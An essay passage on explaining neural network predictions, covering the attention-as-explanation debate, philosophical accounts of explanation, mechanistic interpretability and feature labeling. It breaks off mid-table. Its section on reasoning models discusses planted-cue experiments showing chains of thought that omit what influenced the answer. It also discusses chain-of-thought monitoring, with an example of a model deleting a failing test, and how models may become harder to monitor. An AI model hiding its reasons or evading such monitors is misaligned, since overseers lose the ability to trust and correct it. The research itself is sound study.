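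They trace many unsupported interpretations to people's habit of explaining one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. "It saw the mast" is easy to believe because a person would have looked at the mast. But a network may have learned something else that works equally well. For example, it could tell zebras from salmon by stripes and gills or by savannas and rivers, and its outputs might be identical either way.

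Rizzo and colleagues also suggest a formula for the faithfulness of a whole explanation. A model transforms its input in steps, such as the layers of a network. For each step $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the evidence's "explanatory potential", or how much of that step it covers, and $\phi_i$ is how faithfully the interpretation describes the step. The total is

$$\Phi = \sum_i \varepsilon_i \phi_i.$$

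Multiplying faithfulness by explanatory potential rewards breadth too heavily. For attention weights, the proposed measure of explanatory potential is the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. An account with a faithfulness of 0.9 for a layer with 1 percent of the parameters therefore scores 0.009, while an account with a faithfulness of 0.2 for a layer with half of them scores 0.1, even though it is mostly wrong. If the small layer were where blood pressure affected the rating, the first account would be far more useful to a doctor.

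Complete evidence about a model may still not satisfy the person who receives it. A linear model's weights, for example, describe the entire model. Rizzo and colleagues are confident that these weights can be read as contributions once the features are on a common scale, but they do not expect every non-expert to find this account plausible.

### The debate over attention weights

Attention weights come with an interpretation that many researchers once took for granted. In the networks at the centre of this debate, an encoder reads a text and produces a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, for each word. An attention mechanism then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network uses them to average the hidden states and computes its prediction from the result:

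$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a set of trained weights and $\sigma$ converts the sum into an output such as a probability. Software can display the attention weights as a heatmap over the text. The usual interpretation is that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested this on tasks that included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. In one example, the network gave a review containing the words "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01 (strongly negative), and the attention heatmap highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then found a very different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" and also produced 0.01, with the rest of the network unchanged. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible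 for the score.

Their first experiment compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the slope of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They ranked the words by each measure and computed Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a large set of film reviews, $\tau$ between attention and slopes averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs, when chance would give half. Between attention and the leave-one-out measure, $\tau$ was about 0.3. The slopes and the leave-one-out measure generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

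In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. For the "waste of time" review, the median change was 0.006. In the third experiment, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value on the classification tasks. For many texts, the new weights were almost as different as possible. The exceptions were notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. These contain a few words that are strong signs of the disease, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

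The encoder is probably the reason for most of these results. Jain and Wallace mainly used a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the text in both directions, so the hidden state for one word can contain information about all the others. Suppose a review consists only of "what a waste", and let $\theta \cdot h_t$ be the score that each word would produce alone. An encoder that handles words separately might give scores of 0, 0 and −4. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is −3.2. Swapping the weights of "what" and "waste" changes it to −0.4, so attention matters a great deal. A recurrent encoder might instead spread the information from "waste" across the review and give each word a score of −3.2. Any set of attention weights then produces a total of −3.2. The word "waste" still makes the prediction negative, but the attention weight on it no longer has any effect.

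The experiments support this account. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average $\tau$ between attention and slopes for the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the trained part of the network that computes the attention weights and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, which the network reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

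They began their own tests by forcing the network to give every word equal weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They conclude that if a network does just as well without attention, experiments on that network can't settle whether attention explains anything.

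They then trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. For short sentences from film reviews, attention stayed surprisingly similar. For notes on patients without diabetes it varied a lot, so the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive.

A fairer version of the search for alternatives trains a whole second network to imitate the first one's outputs while using different attention. For each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter minimised

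$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new network, $b$ is the original, TVD measures the difference between their outputs, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second difference counts. They succeeded. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902, despite clearly different attention. But the weights were less extreme than those from the separate searches. In one review where Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to a single word, the new network still spread it over several.

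Finally, they built a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, and tested it with different sets of attention weights. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from the original network, and only 0.700 with weights from the imitator. The results for diabetes were much the same, but on a task about anaemia the imitator's weights worked as well as the original's.

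Trained attention picks out words that help another network do the same task, so it is not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. That independence limits what the result can explain. Knowing that "waste" is a good indicator of a negative review tells us about reviews, but someone who asks why this network returned 0.01 wants to know what "waste" did inside it.

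The imitator does not prove that attention fails to explain predictions either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is doubtful. One hospital's network might rate patients by blood pressure and another's by cholesterol, and the two could agree on every patient so far. Each would need its own explanation, and both explanations could be faithful. Shuffling the attention weights is better evidence because it keeps the same network and hidden states. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on how attention was distributed over the words.

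A more direct test of any heatmap is to erase the words it highlights and see whether the prediction changes, or to keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. But a heatmap can pass this test for the wrong reason. In the recurrent encoder example, erasing "waste" would change the score, so an attention heatmap that highlighted it would pass even though the attention weights made no difference. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such methods assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is often not true of language. For example, erasing "not" from "not bad" reverses what "bad" contributes to the meaning.

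Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one true explanation. Rizzo and colleagues go further, saying that research has disproved the usual interpretation of attention. That claim is too general, because the interpretation holds up fairly well with simple encoders and for the positive diabetes notes. Researchers have to test an interpretation in each network, because the same kind of evidence can support it in one and not in another.

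More recent language models raise the same problem. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word, which models don't always follow. In the cases where most failures occur, the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These figures don't support the guess that a model fails when it attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "Do not". The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, however, and cautions that it does not directly indicate what information the model uses.

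### Language models that state their reasons

A language model can explain its answers in whatever vocabulary the user prefers, so its explanations pass the vocabulary test almost automatically, but they can still be false. For instance, some models describe the method of carrying digits taught in school when they have added two numbers in another way.

Reasoning models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model takes its earlier words as input when it produces later ones. But the text may leave out other things that affect the answer.

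Planted-cue experiments test for such omissions. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably influenced it. The researchers report the share of influenced answers for which the written reasoning acknowledges the cue. For example, a model might switch from B to C on a medical question and justify C with plausible sentences about the patient's symptoms. A doctor could find nothing wrong with the vocabulary, but the explanation omits the professor's remark.

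*Lie to Me* (2026) ran this experiment on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and found that the model acknowledged the cue in 74.8 percent of influenced answers. Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent for the same model in 2025. The later paper suggests three reasons for the gap: its cues were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and its judge, another language model, used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

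The definition matters because mentioning a cue is different from acknowledging its influence. For example, a model might write "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out", then choose C because of the professor and give only medical reasons. The reader will still have the wrong idea of why it chose C. Whether this counts as an acknowledgement may depend on how strict the judge is. Even by the more generous measure, about one influenced answer in four contained no acknowledgement.

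These percentages also don't measure the share of all explanations that are faithful. The experiment works because the researchers planted one cause of the answer, so they know what it is. Nobody has a list of the causes behind the answer to an ordinary question, and a chain of thought that admits to the cue could be wrong about everything else.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models do better on this test than other language models, mentioning cues significantly more often. It hypothesizes that training with rewards based on fixed rules encourages faithful reasoning.

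A chain of thought can also be useful without being a complete explanation. Companies monitor these texts for signs of misbehaviour, and a monitor that reads "I'll delete the failing test" can flag the problem even if the text omits much of what led the model to that decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the text is evidence, and "these are the steps that produced the answer" is an interpretation that needs its own support. A monitor can often use the evidence without relying on an interpretation that strong.

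This evidence may become less informative as models improve. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured two abilities that could make a chain of thought harder to monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the chain of thought contains. If a model needs written steps to reach an answer, much of the process has to appear in the text, but a model that can solve the problem without them may leave the real reason out.

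Wang and colleagues found that models improved at solving problems without written reasoning when their base model had a lower perplexity. A base model is a language model after its initial training, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Some changes in network design also helped models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

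In a December 2026 forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and asks all leading companies to publish figures on this relationship. As this ability grows, a model's written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how it solved a problem, though that reasoning may still be accurate.

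### Correct reasons that the model did not use

One can object that faithfulness matters less than all this suggests, because a justification in domain terms can be correct even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a language model answers that 391 is not a prime number, and adds that 17 × 23 = 391. Anyone can check the multiplication, and it proves that 391 is not prime whether the model calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed. Mathematicians likewise judge a proof by its steps and not by how its author thought of it.

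The objection is right about one of the two things to be explained, the fact in the world. The factors show why 391 is not prime, whether or not the model used them. But they don't show why the model gave that answer, which matters when someone relies on the model for a case they can't check. If the model just calls most odd numbers composite, it will be right about 391 and wrong about 397, which is prime.

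Medical predictions can rarely be justified as conclusively as a multiplication. For the heart-attack patient, D is a good reason to worry about a pressure of 172, but it does not establish how high the risk is, so the doctor still relies on the network's score. A doctor who believes that the score of 2.1 already takes blood pressure into account will not adjust it. But if the network ignores blood pressure, the doctor should consider the patient to be at greater risk than the score indicates. D is medically correct in both cases, but how the doctor should respond to the score depends on how the network computed it.

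Sometimes a prediction can be explained but has no correct justification. Suppose a network takes cholesterol in millimoles per litre, and a clerk enters a patient's level as 201, in milligrams per decilitre, instead of 5.2. The network returns an enormous score. A component trained to write plausible medical reasons could cite the patient's age and blood pressure, and both facts might be true. But the score is enormous because the clerk used the wrong unit, and there is no medical reason for it.

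## The argument that a mechanism is itself an explanation

Statement A ("Unit 212 in layer 3 had activation 4.1") has counted as a hint so far because a cardiologist can't use it. Some philosophers and AI researchers would object that this confuses explaining something with getting someone to understand it. In their view, a true account of how the network produced the score of 2.1 explains the score, whether or not the cardiologist can follow it.

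### Four accounts of explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, complain that AI researchers keep inventing definitions of "explanation" when philosophers of science have worked on the subject for decades. They take four established accounts, each of which has something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two:

- In a deductive-nomological explanation, the event follows by valid deduction from true premises that include a law. A steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
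- In an inductive-statistical explanation, the law only makes the event more probable. A mutated BRCA1 gene helps explain a patient's breast cancer because the mutation raises the risk.
- A causal-mechanical explanation cites some of the causal processes and interactions that led to the event. Noise cancellation works because two sound waves, one of them inverted, meet and interfere.
- A new mechanist explanation identifies the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, without gaps. For protein synthesis, these include ribosomes, messenger RNA and the binding of one to the other.

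Erasmus and colleagues apply all four types of explanation to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In a hospital, its ratings across four categories matched those of radiologists 90 percent of the time. To explain one rating deductively, they would list every weight, the connections between units and the numbers that make up the image, and add the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The rating then follows by arithmetic. The inductive-statistical explanation instead uses facts about the network's training to explain its accuracy. The two causal explanations describe how signals pass through the units and layers.

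One might reply that this works for a toy network but not for one with millions of weights. Their answer is the "indefeasibility thesis", and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The relation between the premises and the event, such as valid deduction, is what makes something an explanation.
2. Adding complexity doesn't break this relation. If we replace one law with ten laws that jointly imply it, the conclusion still follows.
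3. So a more complex explanation may be worse or harder to follow, but it is still an explanation.
4. Large networks are therefore as explainable as small ones, and developers don't have to give up accuracy to keep a network explainable.

This argument concerns complete accounts of a network, and statement A is one line of such an account. Nobody could deduce 2.1 from A alone, and A has far too many gaps to satisfy the new mechanists. A could belong to an inductive-statistical explanation if, say, 95 percent of patients with an activation above 4 in unit 212 got a high score, but A doesn't include that figure. The causal-mechanical account is the least demanding, because it requires only some parts of the causal process. Even on that account, A qualifies only if unit 212 affects the score, and A could still be true if every weight leading out of the unit were zero.

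The complete account has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't separate relevant premises from irrelevant ones. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make a deductive explanation worse but still leave it an explanation, as when someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that the salt was under a hex. Suppose again that every weight leading out of the blood-pressure input is zero. The full calculation would still include the pressure of 172 among its premises and arrive at 2.1. A patient who wanted to know whether blood pressure had raised the score would have to find those zeros among all the other weights.

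The philosopher James Woodward deals with relevance by requiring an explanation to show what would have changed the outcome. Erasmus and colleagues agree that this could help but don't adopt it. They object that Woodward also judges how deep or satisfying an explanation is, and they think such judgements have no bearing on whether something is explainable.

### What interpretation adds

Erasmus and colleagues argue that people find large networks baffling because they lack understanding, not because the networks can't be explained. Most recent philosophers of understanding hold that it requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, such as an ability to "grasp" the explanation. Complexity can stop someone from grasping an explanation without making it any less of an explanation.

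Interpretation, in their sense of the word, is the remedy. It is something one does to an explanation in order to produce another that is easier to understand. There are several ways to do it:

- Replace unfamiliar terms. If an explanation refers throughout to a variable $v$, and $v$ turns out to measure white tissue on the X-ray, one can substitute "white tissue" everywhere.
- Explain fewer cases. A network that computes $|x|$ can be explained for positive inputs by the simpler function $f(x) = x$.
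- Use a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's.
- Express the same function in a more familiar form, such as a decision tree. Unfortunately, trees that closely match a useful network tend to be very large.

The first and third of these are much the same as the translation and approximation that Renftle and colleagues describe. For the heart-attack network, one could take the full calculation, restrict it to patients over 60, name the inputs and simplify until only statement C remained ("The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk"). Kovalerchuk and colleagues would call C an explanation and the calculation a quasi-explanation, while Erasmus and colleagues would call both explanations. To that extent the dispute is about a word. But Erasmus and colleagues' definition also requires an interpretation to show how the new explanation is related to the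 old one, which in practice rules out a version of C that somebody made up because it sounded medical.

Erasmus and colleagues also answer the "pragmatists", who hold that an explanation must suit its audience. They argue that if understanding requires an explanation, a person's failure to understand can't show that there is no explanation. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the pragmatists, who can accept that understanding requires an explanation and still hold that an account nobody can use isn't an explanation.

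### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Proving that an explanation exists does little to help an engineer predict how a network will behave. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Developers choose a network's architecture, but training gives its parts their roles, so nobody knows in advance what each part does. Researchers have to break a capability into smaller functions, find the parts that perform them, and check the result by rebuilding the capability from those parts. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

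Their example of what other methods miss comes from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the network relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers examined the network's internals and found units that respond both to pictures and to written words. Someone who knows about these units can predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

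Kästner and Crook's most detailed case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular units in the first five layers, and grouped the units by what they seemed to detect. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. To check whether these units responded only to a few curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves, and the units responded whatever the colour or fill. Finally, the team set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same design, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a sentence or two can describe it. Early units detect simple edges, and later ones combine these into lines and then curves.

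This is strong evidence that people can understand a mechanism, but they can understand this one because the researchers translated unit numbers into "line" and "curve". The mechanism also explains only how the network detects curves. To understand why the network classified a photograph as a boat, someone would need to know about many more circuits.

Kästner and Crook admit that such research takes far more resources than running an ordinary XAI method, and that it might be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. Critics also worry that people lack the concepts to describe what networks learn. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists invent new concepts all the time. Under the vocabulary test, though, an account that used a new concept would remain a quasi-explanation until people in the domain adopted the term.

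### Does statement A meet the conditions?

Even in mechanistic interpretability, not every fact about the internals counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions. An explanation must be:

- model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it;
- ontic, meaning that it refers to real things, unlike the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it;
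- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, which they don't define, but which usually means that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

Statement A is about the network, and the activation is a number actually stored in the computer's memory. An engineer could falsify A by running the network again and getting a different number. But A fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it doesn't mention what activated the unit or what the activation did next, so it is not an explanation even by the standards of people who study mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a similar example, "The cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms," which refers to real things but leaves out the causal steps.

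To improve on A, an engineer might propose that unit 212 represents high blood pressure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for such a claim from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activation must carry information about blood pressure, so that one can be predicted from the other. Second, the network must use this information, so that removing it makes the predictions worse. Third, it must be possible for the unit to misrepresent blood pressure. If the engineer copies the activation from a patient with high pressure into the calculation for a patient with normal pressure, the network should tend to treat the second patient as having high pressure.

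Statement C fails the same condition as A. It connects inputs to ratings without any steps in between, like the claim that a rod expands because all metals expand when heated. So C, the statement a cardiologist would find most useful, is not a mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wouldn't see this as a problem, since they value other kinds of interpretability too. They want to explain neural networks as scientific objects and are less interested in the fields where people apply them.

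Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss the complete record of a network's calculation for one input, which closely resembles the deductive explanation that Erasmus and colleagues describe. Such a record always exists, and it formally proves that the network produces its output from that input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept it as an explanation, but usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

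They argue that a good explanation is shorter but still has the right steps. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. A table listing every patient's score would be behaviourally faithful to the hospital's network, but it has no intermediate steps to compare.

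Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there are real steps to find, because it would be a miracle if a network predicted new cases so well while its internals corresponded to nothing in the world. But a network that identified zebras by the savanna behind them could also predict well, so good predictions show that the internals correspond to something without showing what it is. They also don't show that people could understand the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their field depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but they offer no argument for it.

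### Understanding instead of explanation

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez responds to Erasmus and colleagues by calling the thesis that opaque systems are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the prediction, known or unknown, because every prediction comes from something, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced a prediction.

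One of his arguments for the second half is weak. He claims that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different sets of weights would be equally accurate. The training data may not determine the weights, but once training ends, they are in a file that the developers can read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take exact knowledge of the weights for granted. Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's weights, but that is because the company keeps them secret.

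His objection about laws is better. A law of nature is general, while a list of weights describes one artefact built for one purpose. This is a good reason not to call the calculation "deductive-nomological", but the calculation may still explain the score, since a rule that holds for only one machine can explain why that machine did something.

Páez also argues that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the network is a mathematical structure and numbers have no causal effect on one another. Causal processes do occur in the hardware, but nobody could usefully match them to the mathematical steps. However, engineers can set an activation to zero in a running network and see the output change. Páez himself thinks a theory like Woodward's, which is about what would happen if things were different, would have suited networks better than the two theories Erasmus and colleagues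 chose.

Páez concludes that the field should stop trying to define "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he describes as an ability to use what one knows. People who understand a network can say what it would do if the input were different, and perhaps fix it or exploit it. Researchers can test whether people have this ability. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice, but not predict its advice in new situations.

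For most users, Páez recommends simplified models of the network, such as short decision trees, which need only be "true enough". Some accounts could meet this standard despite being false in an important way. C, for example, can be right about most of the patients it covers even if the network ignores blood pressure. A doctor who had learned C would then predict most of their ratings correctly, but would be wrong about what would happen if a patient's blood pressure fell and nothing else changed. A test based on Páez's own definition of understanding can reveal the error if it includes questions about such changes.

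### Explanations in terms of reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that leave out the mechanism. He is concerned with people who want to judge whether a decision was justified, such as a prisoner whom a network has rated as likely to reoffend. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Studying the program's code or the electrons in its circuits instead would take far longer.

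We already explain people's decisions by their beliefs. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its reasons, such as a belief that tall buildings would spoil the local parks. They don't need to know what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine that does a person's job should, by default, have to meet the same standard. He claims only that something in networks plays a role similar to beliefs when we predict what they will do, not that networks literally have beliefs.

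For a parole network, one such belief might be that offenders over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness are high risk. If the network had learned only this and a few similar rules, anyone could predict that it would rate a well-behaved first offender of 18, with an offence scoring 7, as low risk. Zerilli holds that an explanation like this is often enough to assess a decision if it is brief and predicts the outputs much better than chance. His example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "There was snow, so it's a wolf" is enough for us to reject the classification, even though it doesn't describe any of the network's units.

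By this standard, statement C explains the patient's rating without A. Zerilli treats successful prediction as evidence that the stated reason actually produced the output, which is the weak point in his argument. He discusses a risk model that doesn't use race but does use criminal history and age, which are both correlated with it. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real pattern. A prisoner who received it would learn something important about the scores but would be wrong about which inputs the model used. C has the same defect if the network ignores blood pressure, and "much better than chance" is too low a standard to exclude such explanations.

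Zerilli accepts that some cases require more. A network might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, when in fact they recover more often because doctors treat them more aggressively. Knowing that the network relied on asthma isn't enough to judge its advice. Engineers repairing a malfunction also need to know about the mechanism. Zerilli assumes that the networks he has in mind are too simple to have hidden motives. That may be fair for a network that scores parole applicants, but the experiments with planted cues show that a language model's stated reasons can't be taken on trust.

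### The person asking and the purpose

Zerilli's prisoner and the engineer want different things from an explanation. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) accounts for this difference by defining a system as opaque to a particular person when that person doesn't know the elements that matter for explaining it. The same network can therefore be opaque to one person and transparent to another.

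Zednik takes six roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues. In the hospital, they might be as follows:

| Role | In the hospital | What they mainly need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The nurse who enters the readings | What goes in and what comes out |
| Executor | The doctor who acts on the score | Why this score, in terms of the patient |
| Decision-subject | The patient | Why this score, in terms of the patient |
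| Data-subject | A past patient in the training records | Which personal information the system holds |
| Examiner | A regulator | Whether the score depends on something it shouldn't |
| Creator | The engineer | Which internal variables lead from input to output |

His "why" questions are about how a system's behaviour relates to the world around it. For most of these people, he argues, making the system transparent involves "looking out" at the world instead of inside the system. A loan officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a serious financial risk, not how the software stores that number.

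But it is hard to know which facts about the world to look for without some information about the model. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the pictures of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect the weather. The commander needs an answer about clouds, which are outside the network, but to find it someone first has to discover which part of the picture the network used.

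Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, focus on how people use explanations. Suppose a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who should pay for the wall. A correct answer for one of them could be useless to the other two.

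Gilpin and colleagues hold that an explanation's purpose determines what information it needs, and the audience's knowledge determines its vocabulary and level of detail. They add that the explanation is also limited by what the system can supply. If a system warns of possible heart failure, they expect a doctor to want the relevant factors in order of concern, a comparison with other patients, and an idea of how the prognosis would change if some of the factors changed. The hospital's network might provide the first through attributions like statement B ("Systolic pressure added 0.8 to the score"). It can't provide a prognosis if it has learned to produce only a risk score.

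### One circuit and two readers

Imagine that blood pressure affects the hospital's score through only three units, one in each layer:

$$u_{31} = g(0.1p - 9), \quad u_{88} = g(2u_{31}), \quad u_{212} = g(0.25u_{88}).$$

Here $p$ is the systolic pressure, and $g$ replaces negative sums with zero. Unit 212 then adds 0.4 times its activation to the score. With a pressure of 172, the activations are 8.2, 16.4 and 4.1, and the circuit adds 1.64 to the score of 2.1. The 4.1 is the number in statement A. (Statement B's figure of 0.8 is smaller because it compares the patient with someone whose pressure is 132, for whom the circuit would add 0.84.)

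A month later the patient returns, and the score is only 0.46. The doctor and the engineer both want to know why, and they receive this description: "Unit 31 had activation 0, so units 88 and 212 also had activation 0 and added nothing to the score. Last time, they added 1.64."

The engineer knows that unit 31 is the only unit that takes in blood pressure, and that it stays at zero for any reading up to 90. A reading that low would be surprising in this patient, so the engineer checks the record and finds that nobody had entered a reading and the software had filled the blank with a zero. The description has explained the drop to the engineer, who can now calculate what the score would be with a real reading and change the software to reject blanks.

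To the doctor, the same description is a hint. It is true, and it shows that something inside the network has changed, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the patient is better. A doctor who saw only the new score might reduce the patient's treatment. "The blood pressure reading was missing, and the network treated it as 90 or lower" would explain the drop to both of them and prompt the doctor to measure the patient's blood pressure.

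The example shows that whether a statement is a hint depends on who receives it and what they want to know, not only on its wording. One could even conclude that there are no hints, only explanations given to the wrong people. With the circuit diagram, the engineer could make sense even of statement A. If the doctor learned to read the diagram too, the same description would also explain the drop to the doctor.

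But the distinction remains once we fix the reader and the question. Whether the description tells this doctor why the score fell is a factual question, and we could test it by asking what the score would have been with a reading of 172. We also can't rely on the doctor to judge whether an explanation is good enough. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer, which found that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the form of an explanation.

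The reader's knowledge also doesn't affect whether an account is true of the model. If the network ignored blood pressure, C could not explain the score to the engineer or the doctor, however well trained they were, though the doctor would be more likely to believe it.

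## Giving domain meanings to the internal parts of language models

The engineer could use the description of unit 31 because a circuit diagram showed that the unit takes in blood pressure. Nobody has such a diagram for a language model, which has billions of weights. Researchers try to get from a statement like A ("Unit 212 in layer 3 had activation 4.1") to one like C ("The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk") by labeling parts of the model. They pick a part, collect texts that activate it and write a label for it. They then test whether the label predicts activations on new text, and whether changing the activation changes the output as the label implies.

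### Choosing a part and writing a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers between them consist of neurons that process each token separately.

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, the obvious parts to label, are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for several concepts.

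Many researchers therefore label directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, like the "mast" vector in concept activation testing. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can find directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions "features", though they are internal to the model and not inputs like age or cholesterol.

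One autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline in which language models write labels for the features and other procedures score the labels. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names".

This step turns a number into a label in words, and the label depends on which texts someone collected. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to cities and weakly to airlines may get a label that leaves out airlines. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that methods that write a label in a single pass work poorly on neurons that respond to several concepts, and they propose dividing the work among several AI agents.

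### Scoring a label

One test gives the label and some new text to another language model, called a simulator, which predicts how active the part will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}},$$

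where a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Suppose unit 212 belonged to a language model that reads doctors' notes, and two people proposed different labels for it. Each phrase in the table counts as one token to keep the arithmetic short.

| Text in the note | Real activation | Predicted from "high blood pressure" | Predicted from "blood pressure, high or not" |
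|---|---|---|---|
| "hypertension" | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| "BP 172/98" | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| "smoker" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "aged 67" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "BP 118/76" | 3 | 0 | 10 |

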